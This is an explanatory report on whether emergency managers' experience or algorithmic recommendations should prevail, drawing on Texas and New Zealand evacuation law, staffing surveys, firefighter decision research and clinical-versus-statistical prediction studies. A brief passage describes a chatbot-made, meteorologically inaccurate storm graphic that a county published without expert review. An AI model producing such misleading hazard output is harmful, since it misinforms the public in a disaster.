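# Emergency managers' authority when algorithms and experience disagree

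## Who decides in an emergency, and what software now recommends

Emergency management is the branch of public administration that prepares for floods, fires, storms, epidemics and industrial accidents, and coordinates response and recovery. Local governments do most of this work. Their officials have always depended on information from others, such as a weather service's forecast, a river gauge reading or a phone call from a deputy on a bridge. A growing share of it now comes from software that points to an action, like clearing a district before midnight or sending a crew to one street before another. Any software output that points to an action is an *algorithmic recommendation*, whether it is a forecast, an alert, a ranking or a drafted plan.

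Sometimes the software's recommendation contradicts what an experienced official believes. *Experiential judgement* is a conclusion a person draws from handling similar cases, often without being able to state the rule behind it. An official who has watched the same creek for twenty winters may be sure it will stay within its banks tonight but unable to explain why.

There are three main views on what should happen when an algorithm and an official's experience disagree. The first leaves the final decision to experienced officials. The second has officials follow a tested algorithm by default. The third divides the power to decide by type of decision. The choice between them depends partly on evidence about accuracy and behaviour. It also depends on who holds the power now, and in many places that is not the most experienced official.

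### Who may order people to leave

A *decision right* is the recognised power to choose an action, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out. The *emergency manager*, who plans for disasters and coordinates agencies during them, often holds few decision rights and advises an elected official who holds the important ones. The *incident commander* directs tactics at the scene, deciding which crews go in and when they pull out. The *dispatcher* takes an emergency call, judges its urgency and sends help. Dispatchers make these decisions many times in a shift, whereas a county may go years without ordering an evacuation, so both people and software have far more dispatch decisions to learn from.

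Texas is a clear example of the usual American arrangement. Its mayors and county judges serve as emergency management directors, according to the V.G. Young Institute of County Government's *Overview of Emergency Management* (2025). A county judge, despite the title, is the elected head of the county's governing body. The judge may appoint an emergency management coordinator, who does the emergency manager's job but has the legal standing of an assistant. If the judge and a mayor disagree, the judge's decision prevails, according to County Progress' *Key Concept*.

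In Texas, local officials' power to order an evacuation dates from 2005. After a run of storms, the governor told the state's Office of Homeland Security to assess hurricane preparedness, and the office recommended clarifying what local officials could do about evacuation, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. Under the resulting act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111*, a county judge or mayor may order out all or part of the population if that official "considers the action necessary" to preserve life or for other disaster work. The decision rests on the official's own opinion, and the clause does not mention probabilities or forecasts or require the official to ask the coordinator. A judge or mayor who gives the order may also compel people who stay behind to leave, and may authorise reasonable force to remove them, under LegalFix's *Section 418.185. Mandatory Evacuation*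 (2019).

In New Zealand, the same power belongs to unelected officials called Controllers, who direct the response. The country's Emergency Management Act 2026 replaced a 2002 law and came into force on 4 September 2026, with some parts to follow later, according to Selwyn District Council's *Emergency Management Act*. In a state of emergency, Controllers may require evacuations, close roads, enter private premises and requisition property, according to the National Emergency Management Agency's *Controllers* (2026), a guide to the bill as it stood in June before its final reading. Local committees or council chief executives appoint them, and must choose people who are "suitably qualified and experienced", a phrase that covers judgement as well as knowledge and skills.

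The June bill also requires the Regional Controller to report, within 14 days of the end of a local emergency, which powers the Controllers used and why. It protects people from civil claims for issuing a hazard warning or failing to issue one. The National Emergency Management Agency reasoned in *Emergency Management Powers* (2026) that fear of liability for mistakes can hold back a timely warning.

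In New Zealand, the Controller who doubts a forecast can also order the evacuation. In Texas, that decision belongs to the judge, who receives both the coordinator's advice and the software's output. The judge may never have run an evacuation and may be looking at the same red area on the same map as the coordinator. A coordinator who disagrees with the software cannot overrule it and can only try to persuade the judge.

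### Authority that rests on being believed

Economic models of organisations distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided, which often lies with whoever holds the information. A county judge who signs whatever the coordinator puts forward keeps formal authority but gives up most of the real authority. The coordinator can lose real authority in turn by forwarding a vendor's evacuation zones without checking them.

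The best evidence on the position of American emergency managers is Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025). Argonne, a federal research laboratory, tried to survey every local emergency management agency it could identify. Between August 2024 and March 2025 it surveyed 7,164, and 1,689 (just under 24%) replied. Of the 51 state-level directors, including the District of Columbia's, 37 replied. Argonne also interviewed officials from four of the five US territories and held 19 small listening sessions with local managers.

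The sample overrepresents large agencies, since about 41% of those serving more than 500,000 people answered, compared with about 20% of those serving fewer than 50,000. Pennsylvania alone supplied 334 of the local responses. Several states that had recently been through hurricanes or fires did not reply, so the state results leave out some of the directors with the most recent disaster experience.

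One manager in the listening sessions summed up the job as "responsibility for everything and authority over nothing". Another described having to get people to act without being able to make them. The reporting lines fit these remarks, since about 72% of local managers said they were one level below their jurisdiction's chief executive and only 2% said they were the chief executive themselves. In some places, a manager who normally reports to the fire chief reports to the city manager or county executive during a declared emergency. The official whose trust matters most in an emergency may therefore be one the manager seldom briefs at other times. Some 27% of local agencies named confusion about the role of emergency management, among elected officials and others, as one of their most significant challenges.

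A manager's influence rests largely on credibility with officials and the public. Emergency managers like to say that "trust is our currency", the news site Grist reported. Software can damage that trust. After Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama published a chatbot-made graphic showing where violent winds might threaten the coast. The graphic was meteorologically inaccurate. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety and heard about the graphic from a meteorologist, told Grist that the manager had been trying to get people to focus on the risk to the county. The chatbot had produced what the manager asked for, but nobody with the right expertise had checked it before it was published.

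### Small offices, uneven experience

Most of these offices are tiny. In Argonne's survey, 57% of local agencies had at most one permanent full-time post, including 22% that had none. Only 9% had more than five. Staffing varies most with population: 73% of agencies in places with fewer than 50,000 people had at most one post, while more than half of those in places above 500,000 had at least ten. Small places answered least often, so staffing nationally is probably somewhat lower than these figures. Of the local managers, 56% also held other official duties, in many cases in the fire service.

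The case for trusting managers' experience depends on how much they have. According to Argonne, 52% of local managers had worked in emergency management for more than ten years, a share that rises to 82% in the largest jurisdictions and falls to 47% in the smallest. But 37% had been in their current post for three years or less, which limits what they can know about the local rivers and roads. Years of service are also only a rough measure of practice. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described to Grist an official who has sent a single alert, fifteen years ago, and now has a chemical plume approaching while the phone rings and the radio blares. Dale thought AI would probably write a better message.

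A one-person office has little time to assess software. Argonne found that 92% of local agencies could use a public warning system and 86% could use digital mapping, either in-house or through another body. For decision-support software, such as evacuation tools, the share was 49%. For artificial intelligence it was 23%, including 11% that had it in-house, and a further 22% of local managers did not know whether they had access. Among state agencies, 58% had some access to AI, but only 11% had it in-house. At both levels, the most common obstacle to new technology was lack of money, followed by lack of staff who could operate it. These figures describe emergency managers and do not cover fire commanders or dispatch centres.

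### A large market and early adoption

In *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a survey for the research organisation RAND, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) counted 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. They divided emergency management into 45 task areas and searched for products between October 2025 and March 2026, using web searches, company databases, exhibitor lists and expert suggestions. Language models collected the details and people checked them. About a quarter of the products were built specifically for emergency management. The researchers found evidence that another quarter had been used in disasters, and nearly half were general tools that might prove useful.

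Of the products Jensen and colleagues counted, some 53% serve disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. More than three quarters of the response products deal with situational awareness or with coordination and decision support. The researchers did not test performance and relied almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves, so their count does not show how many of the products work. One product in five needs another product to function, and most products stop working when the internet connection fails. Disasters can easily cause such a failure, so a manager who relies on one of these products may have to decide without it during the emergency it was bought for.

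Jensen and colleagues concluded that most state and local emergency management offices are still in the early stages of adopting AI, often only aware of it, and that use is concentrated in larger and better-funded places. They drew heavily on Argonne's data, which stop in March 2025, and warned that use may have grown since. Only 3% of state agencies were passing AI tools on to local or tribal agencies, the lowest rate for any technology in Argonne's survey, although state agencies had helped earlier technologies spread this way.

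*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 participants from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. The type of AI participants used most was the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used it for research, note-taking, translation, exercise scenarios and incident action plans, which set out what responders will do in the next operational period. One official, the only emergency manager in the jurisdiction, used a language model at night to do research for plans to be written during the day. A state official used an internal model to cut the time needed to prepare a request for a federal disaster declaration from days to hours.

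Some participants used a model their employer had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts, and said they entered only public information because they did not fully understand where the data went. Managers whose organisations had approved nothing worried that junior staff would miss errors in the output and base recommendations on them. Some participants also feared a loss of human knowledge and judgement. The sample was 49 invited people, so it cannot establish how common any of this is, but disaster experts interviewed by Grist gave a similar account. "Official adoption is pretty low, but people are unofficially using it, absolutely," said Sarah Miller, who teaches emergency management at Pierce College.

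Unofficial use matters for authority because it leaves no trace. A county judge who receives a confidently worded two-page briefing cannot tell that a chatbot wrote the paragraph the advice depends on. Greenberg and Anderson's participants wanted public officials to remain accountable for decisions that draw on AI, which is hard to arrange when the official does not know AI was involved.

### Forecasts, alerts, rankings and drafts

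RAND's researchers sorted products by task. Sorting them by what the user receives is more useful for understanding who decides, because some kinds of output leave more of the decision open than others.

A forecast leaves people the most to decide. It gives an expected quantity or a probability, such as the depth of water at a bridge at 3 a.m. or the likely spread of a fire by evening, and somebody still has to choose a response. Some products now recommend the response as well. Jensen and colleagues describe flood tools, including Google's Flood Hub, that turn predicted depth and timing into recommended protective action.

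Systems that watch for smoke on camera or scan social media for signs of an emerging event send an alert when some measure crosses a threshold. A vendor or an agency set that threshold, perhaps years ago and perhaps for a different county, and the person who receives the alert often cannot see what it is. When no alert comes, a manager may assume that nothing is wrong.

Some software ranks people, places or resources, for example by scoring properties for damage after a storm or matching crews to tasks. The designer has to choose what determines the order, such as the number of people reached per hour or the value of the buildings at risk, and users who see only the finished list may not notice that choice.

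The newest recommendations are drafts of situation reports, plans and public warnings. Grist gave Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, a real warning about flooding on the San Juan River. The New Mexico county that issued it hadn't named itself, the flooded stretch or the people who had to leave. Sutton put the text through a model from EM1, a company that has drawn on Sutton's research. The new version named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through the water. It left blanks for the location and the evacuation area because the model had no information about who was in danger. About a hundred agencies and school districts have contracts with EM1, but none yet uses the software to automate extreme-weather alerts. Dale, in Michigan, would let a chatbot draft a warning but would keep control over sending it.

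Dale's division of labour matches that in products now on the market. Jensen and colleagues found that products for warnings, protective action and evacuation used AI mostly to detect hazards, model their course, compose messages and analyse traffic. Humans or fixed rules still handled sending the alert, issuing the order and moving people. Formal authority has therefore hardly changed, but software affects real authority by shaping what the decision-maker sees and in what order.

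### Three conflicts in one flood

Suppose heavy rain is falling on a river town. The county's software estimates a 20% chance that the river will top the levee before dawn. It is set to recommend evacuation at 10%, so it advises clearing the low-lying district and lists the streets in the order buses should collect people. The emergency manager objects, and the objection could be any of three different kinds.

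The manager may dispute the facts. Two similar storms in recent years crested well below the levee, and the manager doubts that the model accounts for the county's dredging of the channel last summer. The manager therefore thinks the true chance is nearer 3% than 20%. Evidence can in principle settle the disagreement, but one night cannot, because if the levee holds, that is consistent with both estimates. Only a record of many forecasts and outcomes can show whose estimates are more reliable.

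A manager may also accept the 20% and still want to wait. Moving several hundred people in the dark over wet roads is itself dangerous, and people who have left home once may refuse the next time. After the Thomas Fire of 2017, for example, a mudslide in Montecito, California, killed 23 people, and Grist reported that some residents had not wanted to evacuate for a second time in a month. This disagreement is over the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which a manager acts, so a better forecast would not settle it. The right threshold depends on how bad a needless evacuation is compared with a flood that catches people in bed, which the cost-loss rule expresses as a simple ratio.

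In the remaining case, the manager accepts the probability and the threshold but objects to the order of the streets on the list. The software orders them to move the most people per hour, which puts a care home last because wheelchairs take time to load. The manager wants the care home first because its residents cannot get out by themselves. The software's order is correct by its own measure, but that measure leaves out the manager's aim, and neither a longer record of accuracy nor a different threshold would add it.

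These conflicts are easy to confuse, especially when the output combines them. A forecast that gives only a probability keeps the first conflict separate from the others. An alert that reads only "evacuate" merges the probability with the threshold for acting, so a manager who thinks the threshold is wrong may say that the model is wrong. An elected official hearing the disagreement needs to know which one the manager disputes, because the manager's local knowledge bears directly on the dredged channel and much less on how many needless evacuations the town should accept. Acting against the recommendation is an *override* in every case, so if the agency's log records only that an override took place, nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager knew something about the river or wanted something different for the town.

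## The case for leaving the last word to experienced managers

The river-town manager who objects to the software would find plenty of support among people who do similar work. Richio (2024), in *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, interviewed 12 colleagues about software that would advise them at fires. One called AI "just another tool" and said "the decision is still mine". Another said the incident commander remains responsible with or without AI. A third thought that relying on AI in place of a "boots-on-the-ground assessment" could do severe harm. Still, more than 80% wanted the information the software might supply, such as a building's stability or the location of crews inside it.

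Emergency managers hold similar views. American managers who attended the workshops behind *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study, held that AI must supplement human judgement when lives are at stake. Saif Al Dhaheri directs the National Operations Center in the United Arab Emirates, where teams often had 90 seconds to respond to missiles and drones. He told a panel covered in Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) that technology supports the process but "people make the call". Deena Disraelly, a deputy director at the US federal health department, said that deciding whether a developing incident justifies waking state and local officials at night still rests mainly on human judgement "based on experience", according to MeriTalk's *Health Officials*.

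The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025 and now has more models to consult than ever. Dan Brown, its operations chief, said in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Specialists have to decide which models best capture a given storm and how to blend them, so Brown thinks "the specialist becomes more important than ever". His colleague Wallace Hogsett gave a "resounding 'no'" when asked whether AI would replace forecasters, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He said AI models and physics-based models make different kinds of error, which a forecaster who understands both can use.

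All of these people have a stake in the answer, and some also argue that a person must be accountable for the outcome. Their statements are good evidence of what the professions believe. To support that belief, its defenders usually cite research on how firefighters make decisions.

### How an experienced officer decides

In 1985 the psychologist Gary Klein set out to learn how fire officers choose between options when they have almost no time. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, a report for the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident, and the interviewers then went back over it to build a timeline, marking every point at which the officer could have done something else. They identified 156 decision points in 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires.

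The officers rarely thought they had made decisions. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they recognised the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it. There were signs of anyone comparing two or more options side by side in fewer than 12% of cases. The officers settled about 78% of the decision points in under a minute.

Klein and colleagues built the *recognition-primed decision model* from these interviews. An officer takes in cues such as the colour of the smoke, the type of building and the wind, and matches them to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many earlier fires. Memories of one particular fire played a part in only three decisions. Matching the prototype gives the officer a sense of which goals matter, an expectation of what should happen next and a list of possible actions, the most typical first. The officer considers the first action,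 often by imagining how the crew would carry it out, and orders it if it seems workable. If it has a flaw, the officer adjusts it or drops it and considers the next one.

One officer went through the whole sequence in less than a minute at a highway overpass, where a semi-conscious woman who had jumped was hanging on the metal supports of a sign. The officer first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens at the front and the woman lay face down. A second standard strap had the same drawback, and the officer could think of no simple way to adapt it. The officer then remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and called for one.

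The expectations in the prototype matter as much as the actions, because they alert an officer when something is wrong. In another case, an officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what seemed to be the main fire. The water had little effect, and the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet. The officer did not know why but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that the heat, sound and effect of the water did not match the pattern of an ordinary house fire.

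This case is the best argument for giving experienced people the last word, since the officer was right but could not have explained why. A rule requiring a reason before every override might have kept the crew on that floor.

The study shows how officers decide but gives little evidence of how well they do so. Klein and colleagues did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct, and they noticed errors in some of them. At the overpass, the woman slipped out of the belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and a crew on a ladder below caught her. The officer realised only later that a simple rope would have been better. The accounts also came from memory, and the researchers did not formally check whether two of them would classify a decision in the same way. But later studies found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations,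 so the description of how officers decide is fairly secure.

The argument from speed supports incident commanders and dispatchers much better than it supports the manager of an emergency operations centre. An incident commander with thirty seconds has no time to compare options, but a county deciding whether to evacuate usually has hours, and sometimes days.

### What the software's data leave out

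The most common argument for human control that does not depend on speed is that people on the spot know things nobody has entered into the system. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, 19 of whom described information becoming distorted on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had answered calls for abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. Another, with a critically ill patient in a remote area, wanted to launch a helicopter, but a paramedic who had not yet reached the scene refused. Software that ranks calls works from the same distorted descriptions. Some agencies already use AI to interpret callers, but the clinicians said it had limited success. Brown made the same point about hurricane forecasting, where a track algorithm does not take into account live aircraft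 and satellite data on a storm's current structure.

The argument supports whoever can see the patient or the river, but an emergency manager in an operations centre may be looking at the same screen as everyone else. It also weakens as agencies add the missing facts to their models. An engineer could add last summer's dredging to the county's flood model in a few weeks, and the manager would lose the advantage on that point, but there isn't time to do this during a storm.

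A second argument is that disasters destroy the equipment software relies on, including the internet connections that most of the products in RAND's survey need. Little research exists on what happens then. Shams's *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?* reviewed 27 articles and reports, most of them conceptual or based on simulations, and found that few addressed how AI performs when communications are damaged or several disasters strike at once. Nobody can therefore say how badly the software would do. People also lose information in these conditions, and a manager without gauge readings or a phone has to guess too. Ambulance crews told Hou and colleagues about radio messages that never arrived and dispatchers they could barely make out.

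Managers also worry about events that are missing from a model's training data. AI weather models learn patterns from past weather, whereas physics-based models solve equations for the atmosphere. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms, the most severe class. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites work by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, who found that physics-based models outperform AI on record-breaking extremes. If this holds generally, AI models are least reliable in the storms that do the most damage, and someone needs the authority to set them aside.

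The last argument concerns relationships. Henry Walke, who directs readiness and response at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said at the event MeriTalk covered that the crucial signal often comes from a clinician phoning about a traveller with symptoms of Ebola, though people imagine a few analysts spotting it on a thousand screens. Such contacts matter a great deal to emergency managers, who can seldom give orders.

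Research on urban planners suggests that the way experts present software affects this kind of influence. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) summarises a study of two planning organisations in the western United States, based on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation. Both used the same AI simulation of their region's future. Planners at one showed the public its output in full detail, and audiences came to take the pictures for reality and saw little need for the planners. Planners at the other limited the detail, kept the uncertainty visible and remained influential. The planners were looking twenty years ahead and were not facing an emergency, but a county judge could easily respond to a precise evacuation map as the first group's audiences did to the simulation.

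This last argument supports less than its proponents sometimes want. A fire chief may act on a warning because a trusted manager delivered it, even if the manager took it straight from the software. That trust is a reason for the manager to make the phone call, but it doesn't show that the manager is the right person to estimate the depth of the water.

### When experience deserves trust

The main objection to this position comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which Gary Klein himself co-wrote with Daniel Kahneman. The two set out to explore their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, beginning with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments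 had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of certainty persisted.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough for identifiable cues to have a stable relationship with what happens next, and the person has had a chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, skilled players make better bets over time even though they lose many hands. Confidence is a poor guide to whether intuition is trustworthy, because people cannot tell whether their own hunches come from skill, and thin but consistent evidence can make them very sure of themselves.

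Fires in ordinary buildings meet the conditions fairly well. Kahneman and Klein put firefighting among the fields of fairly high regularity, since a building about to collapse probably gives early signs. Feedback is also quick. In one of Klein's cases, an officer expected the smoke to turn white within a minute if the water was reaching the fire, and when it did not, he knew to look further inside. But firefighters may now have fewer chances to learn. One of Richio's interviewees said that experience is "dwindling" because fires are less common than in earlier generations, and that training only partly fills the gap.

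Cardiac calls also qualify, at least for the crew. A paramedic sees many patients with heart trouble and can watch on a monitor whether treatment is working. Dispatchers hear many such calls but can learn from them only if someone reports back what the crew found. Even here, experience plays a smaller role than the recognition model might suggest. Nine of the clinicians in Hou and colleagues' study said that under stress they fall back to the level of their training, and one warned that people who go off instinct "can start to make mistakes". They fall back on a protocol, which is a set of fixed rules.

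A once-in-a-career flood fails the second condition. Rivers follow regular physical laws, but a manager who has never seen this one top its levee has had no chance to learn what it looks like beforehand. Experience may even mislead, because after twenty winters in which the water stayed below the levee, a manager can feel certain that it always will.

Most jobs contain some tasks of each kind. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise*, and their examples include weather forecasters, who predict temperature and rain better than hail, and firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding. The danger is that people may carry confidence earned on one task over to another. Ben Kite, a retired British major general on the panel in the Emirates, thought this sort of misjudgement was usually the cause of failure in a crisis. He said the trouble is "rarely about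 lack of information" and that human biases grow stronger under pressure.

Klein's partial answer is that true experts notice when a situation is unfamiliar. His original study offers some support. It included a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for about a week and was unlike anything the local officers had faced. Recognition accounted for only 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. The officers often deliberated instead, almost always in groups, and eventually brought in consultants. But everybody could see the scale of that fire, whereas a record-breaking flood can look like a smaller one for many hours. Kahneman is concerned about professionals who never notice that they have moved beyond what they know.

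### A weakness the software shares

Defenders of the manager's last word can reply that software also needs past cases. Kahneman and Klein say an algorithm requires, among other things, a body of similar cases, an outcome that people can measure reliably and conditions unlikely to change enough to make the algorithm obsolete. A river that has topped its levee once in a century offers few cases, and dredging or new building upstream changes the conditions. Kahneman, the more sceptical of the two about intuition, agreed with Klein that people must keep supervising algorithms and watching for such changes. On this view, replacing the manager's guess with the model's would still mean relying on an untested judgement.

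The reply is sound for software that learned only from one river's history, but much software draws on more than that, and a model can learn from floods and storms all over the world, while a manager knows a single county. Work by Qiang Sun and colleagues, also cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, examines whether AI models could forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 using what they had learned from extremes elsewhere. AI models' weakness on severe storms may also be narrowing. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), an evaluation of three leading AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, found that the two in operational use improved on the main European physics-based system by a larger margin near cyclones than across the globe. A physics-based flood model can calculate tonight's flood without an earlier example of it, although it does need accurate measurements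 of the channel.

So when neither the software nor the manager has a precedent to go on, the software becomes less reliable, but the manager doesn't become more so. In the river town, the model doesn't include the dredged channel, and an engineer can estimate how much it lowers the water. But a manager who feels that the river will hold at a level it has never reached is relying on experience that nobody in the county has.

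## The case for following a tested algorithm by default

Suppose the river town's county had kept ten years of its flood software's forecasts and its emergency managers' estimates from the same nights, and the software had clearly done better. Some researchers would say that the county should now act on the software's forecast by default, and that a manager could override it only by showing why tonight is different. This argument doesn't apply to software that nobody has compared with experienced people.

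Decision researchers hold most firmly that people should follow a tested algorithm by default, and some economists and legal scholars agree. *In Praise of Computation* (2025), an article in an economics journal, applies the finding that formulas tend to outperform experts to risks to health, safety and the environment. Few emergency managers share this view, since most want AI only as an adviser. The default has more support among people who answer medical calls, some of whom already work this way.

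### Seventy years of comparisons

The argument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of combining the same information about a person. In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the facts informally, while in statistical prediction, a formula calculates an answer from how often similar cases turned out each way. Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers and thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended ones.

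The oldest study in Meehl's book dates from the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored prisoners on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, by adding up the favourable ones. Of the men the score marked as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole. Two prison psychiatrists were right about 85% and 80% of the men they thought safe. In predicting who would break parole, the score was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each question, and a different psychiatrist was better on each. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everybody.

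Later comparisons also mostly favoured formal methods. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In most of the others, the two methods were about equal. Recht describes a second meta-analysis, of 48 predictions, in which 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were close and 10% favoured the specialist. Equal accuracy still supports using the formula, because even an office with one employee can use it at any hour.

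These studies tested psychologists, doctors and others who judged patients, students or prisoners. They are indirect evidence about emergency managers, who judge rivers and fires, and somewhat more direct evidence about dispatchers, who also judge patients.

### Why a simple formula does so well

Recht gives a mathematical explanation, which also shows how limited the result is. Suppose the county's gauges and rain forecasts gave the same readings on a hundred nights, and the river topped the levee on 20 of them. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a flood, 0 for none), so a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives the same probability *p* on all hundred nights scores 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², which simplifies to 0.16 + (*p* − 0.2)². The best forecast is therefore 20%, the past rate, which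 scores 0.16. A manager who says 3% every time scores about 0.19.

The manager can beat 0.16 only by knowing something missing from the data that distinguishes the flood nights from the others. Recht therefore thinks the contest is rigged. If we judge forecasters by their average score on fixed data and a short list of outcomes, a method that counts past cases wins almost by definition, provided the future resembles the past.

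The same calculation shows how inconsistency worsens a forecaster's score. Imagine a manager who says 3% on half of the nights and 37% on the other half, for reasons unconnected with the river. The average forecast is exactly right, but the score is again about 0.19. Behavioural scientists call such variation *noise*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms avoid both noise and bias, according to Conversable Economist's *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (2025). The article gives the example of a doctor who puts too much weight on a similar case seen recently. An emergency manager caught out by last year's storm could easily make the same mistake.

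Some of the noise in human judgment comes from working conditions. *Using natural language processing in facilitating pre-hospital telephone triage of emergency calls* (Gormley, Lockhart and Isaac, 2022) reviews an American study of about 147,000 emergency department visits, in which software sorted patients by urgency more accurately than the triage nurses had. The study linked the nurses' lapses to time pressure, distress, tiredness and hunger. Fatigue doesn't affect software, and a manager in the first month of the job gets the same forecast as one with twenty years' service. This consistency matters because many local emergency managers are new to their posts. But an error in the software also recurs on every shift and in every county that uses it.

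### Rules that emergency services already follow

People who call an ambulance are likely to encounter a version of this approach. According to Gormley and colleagues, the caller usually summarizes the emergency and answers a set of agreed questions, and the call handler chooses from a fixed list of responses. Handlers in the United Kingdom are not clinicians, so most of the medical knowledge is in the script, while Denmark uses nurses and paramedics. Following the protocol strictly catches the most cardiac arrests but also produces many false alarms.

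Staff do not always welcome such rules. For *A qualitative study of employees' opinions on establishing a generic call-centre*, Storhaug, Mead and Steinsbekk (2017) interviewed 14 employees in central Norway, half from an out-of-hours doctors' service and half from a service that answers alarms worn by people living alone. The two services were about to merge, and under the plan nurses would put every enquiry through software that judges its urgency.

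The staff of the doctors' service disagreed about making the software compulsory. Some wanted it only as a supplement because they thought it would get in the way of their experience and their consultations with doctors, though they could accept a requirement for inexperienced operators. Others wanted it to be compulsory for everyone, to stop decisions that had no evidence behind them, and one said that staff were not there "to base advice on one's own opinions."

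Staff also disagreed about *over-triage*, which means treating cases as more urgent than they are. Some expected callers to exaggerate their symptoms and the software to send too many of them to a doctor. Others replied that a doctor should see any patient if there is doubt, and that over-triage is a form of quality assurance. Storhaug and colleagues cite research that supports the worry, but also research suggesting that compulsory software can pick up patients who play down their symptoms.

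This dispute is mostly over the decision threshold. If a script sends too many people to the doctor, the service can raise the threshold for everybody, which is fairer than letting each operator decide when to ignore the script. The interviews, from 2013 and 2014, record what 14 people expected of a system they had not yet used, and none of them was an emergency manager. But they show that support for a default rule can come from the people who would have to follow it.

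### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people sometimes know better than the formula. A table may show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but anyone who knows that Glotz has a broken leg this Friday should disregard the table. The broken leg is too rare to be in the data, anyone can verify it, and it cuts the probability from 90% to almost nothing.

The river-town manager's reasons are weaker than that. The dredging is the strongest, but it might lower the chance of a flood only from 20% to 12%, which is still above the county's threshold. The twenty quiet winters don't count as an exception if the model's gauge records already include them.

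People tend to find too many broken legs because every case has something unusual about it. A manager who looks for a difference between tonight and earlier nights will always find one, and may feel sure that it matters. Suppose a rule makes the right yes-or-no decision on nine nights in ten, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An override helps only on the night the rule is wrong. If the manager's hunches have nothing to do with the river, nine overrides in ten will be wrong. To break even, half of the overrides have to be right. That is five times the rate expected by chance, and it gets harder to reach as the rule gets more accurate.

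Meehl proposed counting how often specialists are right when they say that a case is different, and disregarding those claims if the formula still does better. On this view "always the actuary will have the final word", because only a count can show whether the exceptions were worth making.

Scoring overrides also helps with the hardest case for this position, the fire officer who pulled a crew out of a burning house without being able to say why. No tested algorithm had recommended staying, and Meehl's test does not require an explanation. If a department reviews each incident and finds that officers who feel something is wrong are usually right, that record justifies acting on the feeling.

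### When people reject better advice

People also reject good advice when they have no exception in mind. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five studies of one cause of this. In one study, 361 people at a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done, using eight facts about each. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the paid round, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how they turned out, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

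The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the students and 90–97% more on ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were generally less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen its results. Seeing human forecasts go wrong had no such effect. This is a problem for an agency, because a trial meant to justify following the software also shows staff its mistakes.

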